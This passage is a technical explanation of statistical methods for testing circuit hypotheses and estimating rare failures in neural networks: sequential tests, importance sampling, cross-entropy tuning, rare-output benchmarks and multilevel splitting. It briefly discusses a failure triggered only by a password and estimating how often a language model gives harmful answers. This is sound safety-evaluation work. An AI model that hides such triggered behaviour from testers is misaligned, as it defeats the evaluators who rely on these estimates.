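The lowest coverage in the main text, 0.930, is for the 90% intervals. The main text doesn't state that level, so a reader who assumes 95% would mistake the result for a failure. The Hoeffding intervals covered the true value every time, so their error allowance went unused. The experiment used one compressed network, so it mainly checks the software. The guarantee for other networks rests on Ville's inequality.

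### Predicting the length of a test

He and colleagues prove a lower limit on the cost of any such procedure. Suppose the procedure falsely certifies with probability at most δ and is sure to certify a given true claim eventually. It then needs, on average, at least ln(1/δ)/D runs, where D measures how much one run can tell the true situation apart from the nearest one in which the claim is false. For the claim p ≤ ε, D is the KL divergence between a yes-or-no result with failure rate p and one with failure rate ε:

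D = p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| True failure rate | Least average number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 445 |
| 0.5% | 1,940 |
| 0.8% | 13,800 |

When a circuit's true failure rate is close to the threshold ε, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of samples the test needs. A tester who sets ε just above the failure rate seen in a pilot sample may therefore wait a very long time for a result.

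The limit also helps in planning how many runs a test will need. He and colleagues simulated tests of 1,199 true claims about attention heads in a small language network, and the median number of runs was 2.3 times the limit. They then tested claims about seven larger networks, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they recorded the claim, the candidate heads, and a prediction of the number of runs based on a pilot sample. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 runs for each. The number of runs fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims.

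### Comparing two circuits

To compare how well two circuits match the network, the tester should run both on the same inputs with the same interventions and record the difference in score each time. Some inputs are hard for both circuits, and the difference removes that shared variation. Because the difference lies between −1 and 1, the tester can rescale it and use either kind of confidence sequence, stopping once the interval for the mean difference excludes zero.

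Asiaee compared soft compression with random pruning in this way, at 256 units and a swap probability of 0.5. The softly compressed network disagreed with the original less often than the randomly pruned one, by an estimated 3.3 percentage points. The Hoeffding interval extended 6.7 points either way, so it included zero and left open which method was better. The betting interval, computed from the same data, extended only 1.6 points either way, so it excluded zero and favored soft compression.

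### Testing many circuits

Suppose a laboratory tests 20 circuits at 95% confidence, all with failure rates just above ε. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one circuit passes is up to 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, in which the tester gives each of K circuits an error allowance of δ/K. The chance of any false pass is then at most δ, even if the results depend on one another, so the tester can run all the circuits on the same sentences.

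With the correction, the number of runs needed per circuit grows only with the logarithm of K. If no run shows a disagreement, establishing p ≤ 0.01 takes 299 runs for one circuit, 597 for each of 20 circuits, and 986 for each of 1,000. Asiaee recommends the correction for scans over many components and suggests showing the uncorrected estimates alongside.

A laboratory that screens hundreds of circuits may accept a small share of false passes among its passes. The expected value of that share is the false discovery rate, which the e-BH procedure controls using the capital from betting games. With K circuits and a target rate of δ, the tester finds the largest k for which k circuits each have a capital of at least K/(kδ), and passes those k. For 100 circuits and a target of 5%, Bonferroni requires a capital of 2,000 for any circuit to pass, while e-BH requires only 200 if ten circuits reach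 it.

This also works when the results depend on one another. He and his colleagues applied it to all 224 claims they had recorded, including one they never tested. Each of the 220 certified claims had a capital of at least 20, so the false discovery rate was at most 224/(220 × 20), or 5.1%. Because so many claims passed, the correction barely weakened the guarantee. It would weaken it much more in a search where most candidates are bad.

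Whether a correction is needed depends on the claim. If a circuit must pass all of several tests, for instance under both zero and mean ablation, each test can use the full δ. A bad circuit violates at least one requirement, so it can be accepted only if it passes that requirement's test by mistake, which happens with probability at most δ. Younes and Simmons divided the error allowance among the parts of such a claim, which is more cautious than necessary. Legay and Delahaye's rule for false acceptance uses the largest allowance instead of the sum. Adding requirements does make good circuits more likely to be rejected, since each test is another chance to fail one by mistake.

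When the claim is that *some* set of at most k heads suffices, every additional candidate adds another chance of a false pass. He and colleagues tested the informal approach, which estimates every candidate set's success rate on the same prompts and accepts the claim if any estimate exceeds the threshold. When the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this approach accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own procedure averages the capital over all candidates and accepts the claim only once the average reaches 1/δ. It accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 simulated tests.

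They also found a way to test candidates from an open-ended search. The jth candidate proposed gets 1/(j(j + 1)) of the starting capital. Only runs made after the proposal count towards that candidate's test, which keeps its discovery data and test data separate even if the search continues during the test. The number of runs needed depends on how early the search proposes a good candidate, and hardly at all on the number of possible sets, which reached 10²⁶ in their larger networks. Dividing the capital equally among all possible sets would have taken a median of 3.4 times as many runs.

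The opposite claim, that no smaller set suffices, requires evidence against every smaller set, but no correction for multiple comparisons. In the larger networks, ruling out all single heads took roughly 1,000 runs, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

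## Finding rare failures by importance sampling

Importance sampling can make rare failures appear sooner, which a sequential test can't do even though it can stop early. The tester draws sentences and interventions from a proposal distribution that makes failures more common than they are under D and Π, then weights each result to correct for the change. If the tester has a good idea of where the failures are, this can reduce the number of runs by a factor of thousands. But if the tester overlooks some failures, the estimate can be far too low, and the tester may be unable to tell from the data.

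### The cost of plain sampling

Under plain sampling, each run is a failure with probability p, so the failure rate observed in n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. The expected number of failures is np, so this requires about 100/p runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 10¹¹ runs for a probability of one in a billion.

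Showing at 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below some small ε takes about 3/ε runs without a failure, while measuring a p of that size to within 10% takes about 33 times as many. Most published circuits fail often enough for plain sampling to do both. Measuring a failure rate this accurately takes about 10,000 runs if the rate is 1%, and 100 million if it is one in a million.

### Reweighting the runs

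Let x stand for everything the tester draws in one run, the sentence and the intervention together. Let d(x) be its probability under D and Π, and q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution. Let F(x) be 1 if the circuit and the network disagree on x, and 0 otherwise. The tester draws x₁, ..., xₙ from q and computes

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), where w(x) = d(x)/q(x).

If the proposal draws a sentence 5,000 times as often as D does, a failure on it counts for only 1/5,000. The estimate is right on average because the q(x) in the denominator cancels the q(x) with which x turns up:

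Σ q(x) · (d(x)/q(x)) · F(x) = Σ d(x) F(x) = p.

This requires q(x) to be above zero for every possible failure. A failure that the proposal never draws is simply missing from the sum.

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Let r be the probability that a draw from the proposal is a failure, and let V be the variance of the weights among those failures after dividing each weight by their average. Then

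(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + V/r].

The first part is large when the proposal rarely produces failures. The second is large when the proposal produces some kinds of failure much more often than others, relative to how common each kind is under D and Π.

Both parts vanish for one ideal proposal, q*(x) = d(x)F(x)/p, which draws only failures, in their original proportions. Every weight is then equal to p, so a single run gives p exactly. Testers can't use this proposal, because writing it down requires knowing p and every failure. But they can aim to make failures common without changing their relative proportions.

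### A worked example

Suppose some feature, such as a particular object in the sentence, occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs, and the circuit fails on half of those inputs and no others. Then p = 0.00005, and plain sampling needs 2 million runs for a relative error of 10%.

A tester who suspects the feature can toss a coin before each run and draw the input from D if it lands heads, or from only the inputs with the feature if it lands tails. This proposal draws each input with the feature about 5,000 times as often as D does, so its weight is about 0.0002. It draws every other input half as often, so the weight is 2. A quarter of all runs are failures, and they all have the same weight. With r = 0.25 and V = 0, the formula gives a squared relative error of 3/n, which falls to 0.01 at n = 300. Those 300 runs contain about 75 failures, so the estimated failure rate is about 75 × 0.0002/300 = 0.00005,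 which matches the true rate under D.

The same test can miss a second kind of failure that the tester doesn't suspect. In this example, it occurs on inputs without the feature and has a total probability of 0.0001 under D, so the true p is 0.00015. Each of the 300 runs finds it with probability 0.00005, so there is about a 98.5% chance that all of them miss it. If they do, the tester sees the same 75 or so failures as before and again reports about 0.00005, a third of the true value. The usual 95% interval, about 0.00004 to 0.00006, looks very precise.

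In the other 1.5% of cases, the sample includes a failure of the second kind, nearly always just one. Its weight of 2 adds 2/300 to the estimate, raising it to about 0.0067, or 45 times the true value. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because a few large overestimates balance many underestimates.

| Source of the runs | Runs for 10% error, failures only with the feature | Runs for 10% error, with the second kind added |
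|---|---|---|
| All from D | 2,000,000 | 667,000 |
| Half from D, half from inputs with the feature | 300 | 889,000 |
| All from inputs with the feature | 100 | impossible |

The half-and-half proposal is worse than plain sampling when the second kind of failure is present. Drawing only from inputs with the feature is the most efficient option if the tester's theory is right, but if the theory is wrong, the estimate settles at 0.00005 no matter how many samples the tester draws.

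Common diagnostics don't help either. The effective sample size, for example, compares the weights in the sample and falls when a few of them dominate. Here the 75 observed failures all have the same weight, so it is as high as it can be. Yang and colleagues point out that, in general, observed weights cannot certify coverage of failures missing from the sample.

### What can be bounded without assumptions

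The 300 runs do support one valid upper limit on p. About 150 of them are ordinary draws from D, and if none of those is a failure, the zero-failure formula limits p to about 2% at 95% confidence. This limit is about 130 times the true value of 0.00015, but it holds wherever the failures are. The other 150 runs barely tighten it because they concern only one input in 10,000.

No choice of proposal avoids this. A proposal that draws some inputs more often than D must draw others less often. Suppose the tester wants to rule out a failure rate of u without making assumptions about the failures. If D can be divided into pieces of probability u, at least one piece has probability u or less under the proposal, and the failures could all be in that piece. The chance that n runs miss them is then at least (1 − u)ⁿ, which is the chance under plain sampling. So n runs without a failure can never give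 an assumption-free limit better than about 3/n. Importance sampling helps a tester who knows something about the failures, and how good the result is depends on that knowledge.

A tester could report both numbers, for example: "We estimate that failures involving this feature have a probability of 0.00005, give or take 10%. Over all inputs, we can show only that p is below 2%." To strengthen the second statement, the tester has to do more runs on ordinary draws.

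Because the weights here have a known maximum, the methods for bounded scores give a valid confidence bound on the weighted estimate, with scores between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. With 300 runs, though, the upper limit cannot fall below about 2%, for the reason just given. Asiaee's aimed sampling of interventions capped its weights in the same way.

### Tuning the proposal by cross-entropy

The tester may not know which feature to look for. The cross-entropy method learns a proposal from the failures found so far. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2012) adapted it to systems that move at random from state to state.

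The tester first chooses a family of proposals with a few adjustable parameters. The aim is to find the member closest to the ideal proposal q*, as measured by the KL divergence from q* to that member. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the average of log q(x) over failures drawn in their original proportions. The tester can't draw failures in those proportions but can estimate the average with importance sampling itself:

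1. Draw a batch from the current proposal.
2. Keep the failures, each with its weight w.
3. Choose the parameters that maximise Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ) log q(xᵢ).
4. Repeat with the new proposal until the parameters settle, then draw the final sample.

In Jégourel and colleagues' systems, a list of rules determines what can happen next, and each rule has a rate. The proposal multiplies each rate by a parameter. The update raises a rule's parameter if the rule fired more often in the weighted runs where the rare event occurred than expected from its current rate, and lowers it if the rule fired less often. A system with 10¹⁵ states needed only three parameters. Jégourel and colleagues proved that the best setting is unique, apart from a common scale factor, but not that the updates always reach it.

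One of their test systems has six types of component that break down and get repaired at random. The rare event is all components of one type being broken at once before the system returns to full working order. With 10,000 runs per round, their long-run average was 1.7% below the exact value from the model checker PRISM, and the variance was more than 100,000 times smaller than under plain sampling. In a chemical system too large for an exact check, they estimated that the variance was about 10 million times smaller.

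The method has two weaknesses that matter for circuits. First, it needs at least a few failures to start from, and Jégourel and colleagues sometimes had to try random parameters until a failure appeared. Second, if a rule plays no part in one batch of runs that end in failure, the update sets its parameter to zero and the rule never fires again. They halved the parameter in such cases instead.

In the chemical system, the first, untuned proposal appeared to have very low variance, but later rounds showed that it didn't. Jégourel and colleagues caution that the variance in the sample "may be a very poor indicator of the true variance". Runs that reached the rare event also became less frequent at some points while the proposal was improving, so a high share of such runs doesn't prove that a proposal is good.

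For the indirect-object circuit, the update would be simple. D fills each slot in a template independently, so the proposal can give each slot its own list of probabilities. The new probability of an option is its share of the total weight of the failures. Suppose D picks one of 50 objects with equal probability, and a pilot sample contains ten failures, eight with a necklace and two with a ring. The new proposal draws a necklace 80% of the time instead of 2%, and each failure with a necklace gets a weight of 0.02/0.8, or 0.025. But the new proposal never draws the other 48 objects, so a tester should mix it with D, as in the coin-toss example, before drawing the final sample.

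### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the first benchmark for this problem in language networks. They estimated the probability that a network's top-ranked next token (a word or piece of a word) is a particular unlikely one when the input is random. They tested three small networks, with one, two and four layers, on eight input distributions, such as hexadecimal strings, random English words, or Python code ending in a colon. In every distribution, each position is drawn independently of the others.

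For most combinations of network and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the network about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so plain sampling would usually miss the target. To find the true probabilities, they ran each network on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Even with that many inputs, a target with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times, so its estimate would have a relative error of nearly 50%.

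Two of the four methods are importance samplers. The independent-token-gradient sampler changes the token probabilities at each position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token at that position would raise the target's logit on average. If this score is s, the sampler multiplies the token's original probability by e^(s/T) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A lower temperature T makes the sampler favour high scores more strongly. At T = 1, a token with a score of 2 has its probability raised about seven times as much as a token with a score of 0. The scores and the proposal distribution depend on each other, so the sampler refines both over 256 batches of 256 inputs.

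Treating positions separately misses combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are identical, no single token has a high score. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler avoids this by scoring the whole input. Its proposal is proportional to

d(x) · e^(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the target's logit on input x. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the sampler takes a random walk. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in the right proportions in the long run. It discards the early steps, before the walk has settled.

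The other two methods work even if the target token is never the top output in any sample. Quadratic logit decomposition records the network's internal state just before the output for 65,536 random inputs. It splits each state into a part along one direction that matters for the target and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. This produces 4.3 billion artificial states, and the method counts how many of them would produce the target. The second method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and extrapolates to the point where the gap is zero.

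Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss based on the ratio of true to estimated probability. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent-token-gradient sampler | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampler | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
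| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Bell-curve baseline | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both samplers beat the other methods at every network size. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler did best on the four-layer network, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger networks. But the best average loss in the table is 1.37, so even the samplers' estimates were often wrong by a large factor.

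The samplers often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted using the true probabilities of other targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a real tester wouldn't have these probabilities, because they are what the tester is trying to find. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

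The choice of loss can change which method ranks higher. Parulekar and Liu compared quadratic logit decomposition with their own method, a form of splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. When the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better on the one-layer and four-layer networks and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. For a safety claim about a circuit, overestimating the probability of failure is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

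Wu and Hilton also describe a network that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that yields one particular string is computationally infeasible, so an importance sampler would estimate that string's probability as zero. Treating the output as random easily gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Importance sampling could similarly miss a circuit's failure if something outside the circuit responds only to a password, because the sampler has no gradient to follow until the whole password is present.

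This is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that reason from internal states, even though those methods performed worse than the samplers. One weakness of quadratic logit decomposition is that it treats the two parts of each state as independent when they are only uncorrelated. With many more samples, it improved at first but levelled off before matching the samplers.

### Altered networks as proposals

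Wu and Hilton varied the input and let the network answer deterministically. Later work fixes the prompt and estimates how often a network that picks its words at random will produce a rare kind of answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this for harmful answers. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

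Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of the network, which gives harmful answers more often, as the proposal distribution. They sample answers from the copy, have another language model judge each one, and weight it by its probability under the original network divided by its probability under the copy. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also makes them less like the ones the original would give, which raises the variance of the estimate. They choose the strength by applying the cross-entropy method to a tenth of the requests, then use that strength for all of them.

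Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. The comparison can't confirm estimates much below that level, because the reference values came from 10,000 answers per request. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, a sample of that size has one expected hit, and even ten hits would leave a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The method also produced far smaller estimates that 10,000 answers couldn't check, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹². Such an estimate might mean that harmful answers are extremely rare, or that the altered copy doesn't produce the kind of harmful answer the original would give.

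Angell and colleagues also mix the original network's probabilities into the copy's at every word, so the copy can produce any answer the original can. This meets the formal condition for an unbiased estimate but gives weak protection against missed failures. If the original supplies half of each word's probability, the weight of a ten-word answer can still reach 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the limit doubles with each additional word. Tossing a coin once per answer to choose which network writes the whole answer would keep every weight at 2 or below.

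Iterative Unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains the altered copy instead of choosing it from a ready-made family. Training rewards the copy for moving towards the rare event and penalises it for departing from the original network, and the method adjusts the balance between the two as training proceeds. The event stays rare if the penalty is too large, but if it is too small, the copy reaches the event by only a few easy routes and the estimates come out far too low.

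To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues needed rare events with known probabilities. In their main test, the event is a given token appearing anywhere in a short continuation. At each step, a language network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so an ordinary run provides information about the target token even if it never appears. Adding up the target's probabilities over about a million runs gave reference values with errors of around 1%, even for events near one in a billion.

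The trained copy needed far fewer samples than plain sampling for the rarest events. For 50-token continuations from GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, it needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method was still about 950 times more efficient.

For more common or more complicated events, the gain shrinks or disappears:

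| Event in ten tokens from GPT-2 Small | Probability | Saving in samples | Saving with training included |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 0.0026 | 12 times | none (59 times dearer) |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 0.0000013 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 0.0000037 | 196 times | 11 times |

The event in the last row can happen in six different orders, and a good proposal has to cover them all. Circuit failures might well resemble this case, since a circuit can fail for several unrelated reasons.

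Yang and colleagues also tried other ways of reaching the same events. A version of the cross-entropy method that trained the copy's weights made one event only 1.6 times as frequent and produced two rarer ones once each in 64,000 samples. A version without importance weights concentrated on the examples it had already found and severely underestimated the probability. They tested a random-walk sampler by Dorman and colleagues on five events. It did well on the most common one but recorded no hits for the three rarest, which had probabilities from about 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A walk like this can pass the standard convergence check without ever visiting the event.

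The choice of error measure can also hide a failure of this kind. Under mean squared relative error, a common measure, an estimator that always returns zero scores exactly 1. Plain sampling with 128 runs scores about 8 million when the probability is 10⁻⁹, so always returning zero appears to be a huge improvement. Yang and colleagues found a real case in which the event with the worst estimates showed the greatest apparent gain. They preferred to report how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of repetitions, and to count an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

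### Scoring the disagreement between circuit and network

None of these papers tests a circuit hypothesis. In the closest work on circuits and compressed networks, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ranked a million sentence pairs by divergence but drew them all by plain sampling, and Asiaee aimed interventions at suspect units but did not use a measure of how close each run came to disagreement. The approach below therefore adapts importance sampling to circuit hypotheses and still needs testing.

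The samplers need a score that rises as an input gets closer to a failure. "Agree" and "disagree" are no use for this, because nearly every run agrees and gives no direction in which to search. Wu and Hilton's bell-curve baseline suggests an alternative, since it measures how far the target's logit falls short of the highest one. For a circuit, take the network's top-ranked answer and compute

margin = (circuit's highest logit for any other answer) − (circuit's logit for the network's answer).

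A positive margin means that the circuit disagrees with the network. If the network prefers "Mary" and the circuit's logit for "Mary" is 0.4 above its logit for "John", the margin is −0.4, which is close to a disagreement. If the circuit's logit for "John" is higher by 2, the margin is 2. The tester can use this margin in place of the target's logit in either of Wu and Hilton's samplers. The Metropolis–Hastings proposal becomes proportional to d(x) · e^(margin/T), where x includes the intervention. With resample ablation, the random walk can change a word in either of the two sentences.

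This margin has a gap in it. Its gradient shows how to change the circuit's answer while the network's stays the same. It doesn't show how to change the network's answer while the circuit's stays the same, and a circuit that never reproduces the network's own mistakes fails in just this way. When there are only two candidate names, a better score is the negative product

−(network's logit difference) × (circuit's logit difference).

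It is also positive exactly when the two disagree, and its gradient covers both ways they can disagree. This matters because, as Yang and colleagues explain, a score that is low on some real failures steers the proposal away from them and makes the estimate too low, while a score that is high on some harmless inputs only wastes runs.

If the criterion is based on divergence, the score can be the divergence. Among uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's million pairs, the largest divergence for the indirect-object circuit was 14.64. If a tester had set a cut-off of 15 in advance, the sample would contain no failures, and the zero-failure formula would limit p to about three in a million. The tester could then use an importance sampler that favours high divergence to search for pairs beyond the cut-off and estimate how common they are.

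The tester can partly check such a sampler before relying on it. Wu and Hilton set the temperature using more common targets, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. A circuit tester could first compare the weighted estimate of how often the divergence exceeds 9.25 with the 1% found by plain sampling. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, because the most extreme failures may come from a different kind of sentence.

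Random walks also complicate the statistics. Successive steps are correlated, so the bounds for independent runs don't apply, and the sampler has to estimate the constant that turns its scores into probabilities. It would be safer to use the walk only for exploration. The tester could collect the failures the walk finds, fit slot probabilities to them by cross-entropy, mix the result with D and Π, and finalize this proposal before drawing a fresh sample. The draws in that sample would be independent, and their weights would be known and have a known maximum.

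If D consists of sentences generated by a language model, the proposal could be a copy of that model, not of the network under study, retrained with the disagreement score as its training signal. Each sentence's weight is again a ratio of two probabilities that the tester can compute. Wu and Hilton suggest using generated inputs of this kind to move beyond inputs made of independent tokens.

The basic difficulty in the worked example remains. Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015) write in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* that the error of importance sampling is hard to bound formally unless the proposal is known to be perfect, whereas splitting comes with usable confidence intervals. If a circuit tester finds a new kind of failure through importance sampling, one verified disagreement is enough to show that the failure is real, whatever the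 proposal was. A low estimate of the failure rate is much weaker evidence, because it depends on the search having found every kind of failure that matters.

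## Reaching rare failures in stages

Multilevel splitting, also called importance splitting, treats a rare failure as the last in a chain of nested events, each fairly likely once the previous one has occurred. The tester estimates each conditional probability and multiplies the estimates together, without needing a proposal distribution. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces the method to the 1950s. Physicists used it to study neutrons entering a thick shield. Very few neutrons get through, but many of those that reach one depth also reach a slightly greater one.

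Let s(x) be a score that is at least 0 exactly when x is a failure, and let L₁ < L₂ < ... < L_K = 0 be a series of levels. Then

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × ... × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_K₋₁).

### The algorithm

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a version that chooses its levels as it goes:

1. Draw n inputs, called particles, from the original distribution, and score them.
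2. Set a threshold that a chosen share of the particles reach, such as the top tenth. If this threshold would be above 0, use 0.
3. Multiply the running estimate of p by the share of particles that reach the threshold.
4. Discard the other particles and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
5. Move every particle by a random walk that never goes below the threshold.
6. Score the particles again and return to step 2, stopping once the threshold is 0.

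Step 5 is necessary because copying produces no new inputs, so without it the best score could never exceed the best in the first sample. The walk is a Metropolis–Hastings Markov chain that also rejects any change that takes the score below the threshold, so in the long run the particles follow the original distribution restricted to inputs that score above the threshold.

### The saving in an ideal case

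Suppose p is 0.00001 and the algorithm gets there in five levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1. If the n particles at every level were independent draws from the right distribution, the relative error would be roughly

√((1/n) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the conditional probability at level i. Each level contributes 0.9/0.1 = 9 to the sum. With 1,000 particles, the relative error is √(45/1,000), or about 21%. Plain sampling needs about 2.2 million runs to do as well.

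More levels reduce the error further, but with diminishing returns:

| Equal levels | Conditional probability at each | Relative error with 1,000 particles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 1,000% |
| 2 | 0.0032 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 12% |

These figures leave out the runs used by the random walks. If each particle takes 100 steps between levels, five levels need about 400,000 runs, less than a fifth of what plain sampling needs. With 1,000 steps, they need about 4 million, which is more than plain sampling needs. The advantage of splitting grows as failures get rarer, because it needs only one more level each time p falls by a factor of ten. For a p of one in a billion, nine levels with 1,000 steps take about 8 million runs, while plain sampling needs 12 billion for the same error.

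### How statistical model checkers choose levels

Statistical model checking usually deals with systems that change over time. A simulation that reaches a level can be saved there and restarted several times. The system's own randomness makes the copies diverge, so no separate random walk is needed. A circuit test has no such intermediate state, because the only randomness is in which sentence and intervention the tester draws.

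The score is usually called an importance function. Jegourel and colleagues say an ideal one would rank states by their chance of eventually leading to the failure. At minimum, it must reach its final value exactly when the failure happens.

Engineers can sometimes define the levels from their knowledge of the system. In *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (2016), Cappart, Limbrée and colleagues studied simulated train collisions at a Belgian station after planting an error in its control data. The first level was reached when the system had set two conflicting routes at once, the second when two trains on such routes were one track segment apart, and the third when they collided. With the planted error, collisions happened on about 94% of simulated days, so the example shows how to choose levels but doesn't test the method on a rare event.

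Evenly spaced levels can work badly. Jegourel and colleagues studied a system of ten counters that rise or reset at random, with a score from 0 to 99. Evenly spaced levels produced no successful runs until the last two were about five points apart, and they settled on levels of 80, 90, 95 and 99 by trial and error. A single hard step can make an estimate unreliable. If four levels each have a conditional probability of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.00016, p is still 0.00001, but 1,000 particles have an 85% chance of all failing at the last step, which makes the estimate zero.

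Adaptive thresholds avoid most of this trial and error. Jegourel and colleagues suggest finding good levels with an adaptive run, then fixing them for the final estimate. Fixed levels are also easier to run on many processors. For a system of 150 dining philosophers and an event with a probability of about one in a million, an adaptive run with 109 levels took 5.4 seconds. The researchers estimated that plain sampling would need 2.3 hours for the same precision. Averaging five parallel runs with five fixed levels gave almost the same precision in 3.7 seconds.

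Software can also derive an importance function by searching backwards from the failure and counting how many transitions away each state is. In *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025) built a system for which this count is misleading, because its failure depends on several components breaking and being repaired at particular times. The true probability of failure was about 5 × 10⁻⁷. After 50,000 runs, splitting with the ordinary count gave an estimate of 0 with a zero-width confidence interval. Splitting with a count that reflected the timers gave 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, plus or minus 2.6 × 10⁻⁷.

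A more detailed backwards search did not always help. When it went much further than the ten steps that matter, simulation effort went to irrelevant levels, and in a 30-minute test the interval missed the true value. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) describes the same trade-off for thresholds, where most runs die out before the target if there are too few, and the overhead becomes large if there are too many.

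### What the error bounds assume

Error bounds for splitting are often easier to defend than those for importance sampling because the estimate contains no weights. Each factor is an ordinary proportion, and the tester can choose levels so that none of these proportions is small. Jegourel and colleagues give a confidence interval based on the error formula above. In the five-level example, an estimate of 0.00001 has a 95% interval from about 0.000007 to 0.000017.

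But that interval is valid only if the particles at each level represent all the inputs above the threshold. Suppose the circuit in the example also fails on a group of inputs with a total probability of 0.0001, and that all similar inputs outside the group have low scores. The true p is then 0.00011. Ideal moves would reach this group, since it makes up 0.1% of the inputs above the first threshold, 1% above the second and 10% above the third. A walk that changes one word at a time can't reach it, because every path leads through inputs below the threshold.

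In about 90% of runs, all 1,000 initial particles miss the group, and the estimate is near 0.00001, an eleventh of the true value. In the other runs, usually one particle lands in the group and its copies survive every level, so the estimate is near 0.001, nine times too high. The rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates on average, as they do in importance sampling.

If the levels are fixed in advance and the moves preserve the distribution above each threshold, the estimate is right on average even if the particles mix badly. It also can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true p at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 0.00001 therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that p is at least 0.0000005. But a sampled guarantee needs an upper limit on p, and to get one the tester has to assume that the particles mixed well.

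### Splitting on image networks

Webb and colleagues applied the method to neural networks to estimate how often a random disturbance of an input makes a network violate a property, such as labeling an image correctly. For labels, their score is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class.

The first test used a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of its 500 properties could be violated and 328 could not. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 steps between levels, splitting found a violation of all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed eight of the 172. It also took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting.

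They then disturbed images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs). The largest network had about 2 million parameters. Splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever the failures were common enough to compare the two. The CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as the MNIST digits and needed more steps between levels for similar accuracy. On the collision network, keeping a larger share of particles at each level biased the estimates for rarer violations. A larger share means more levels, which probably lets more error from imperfect mixing build up.

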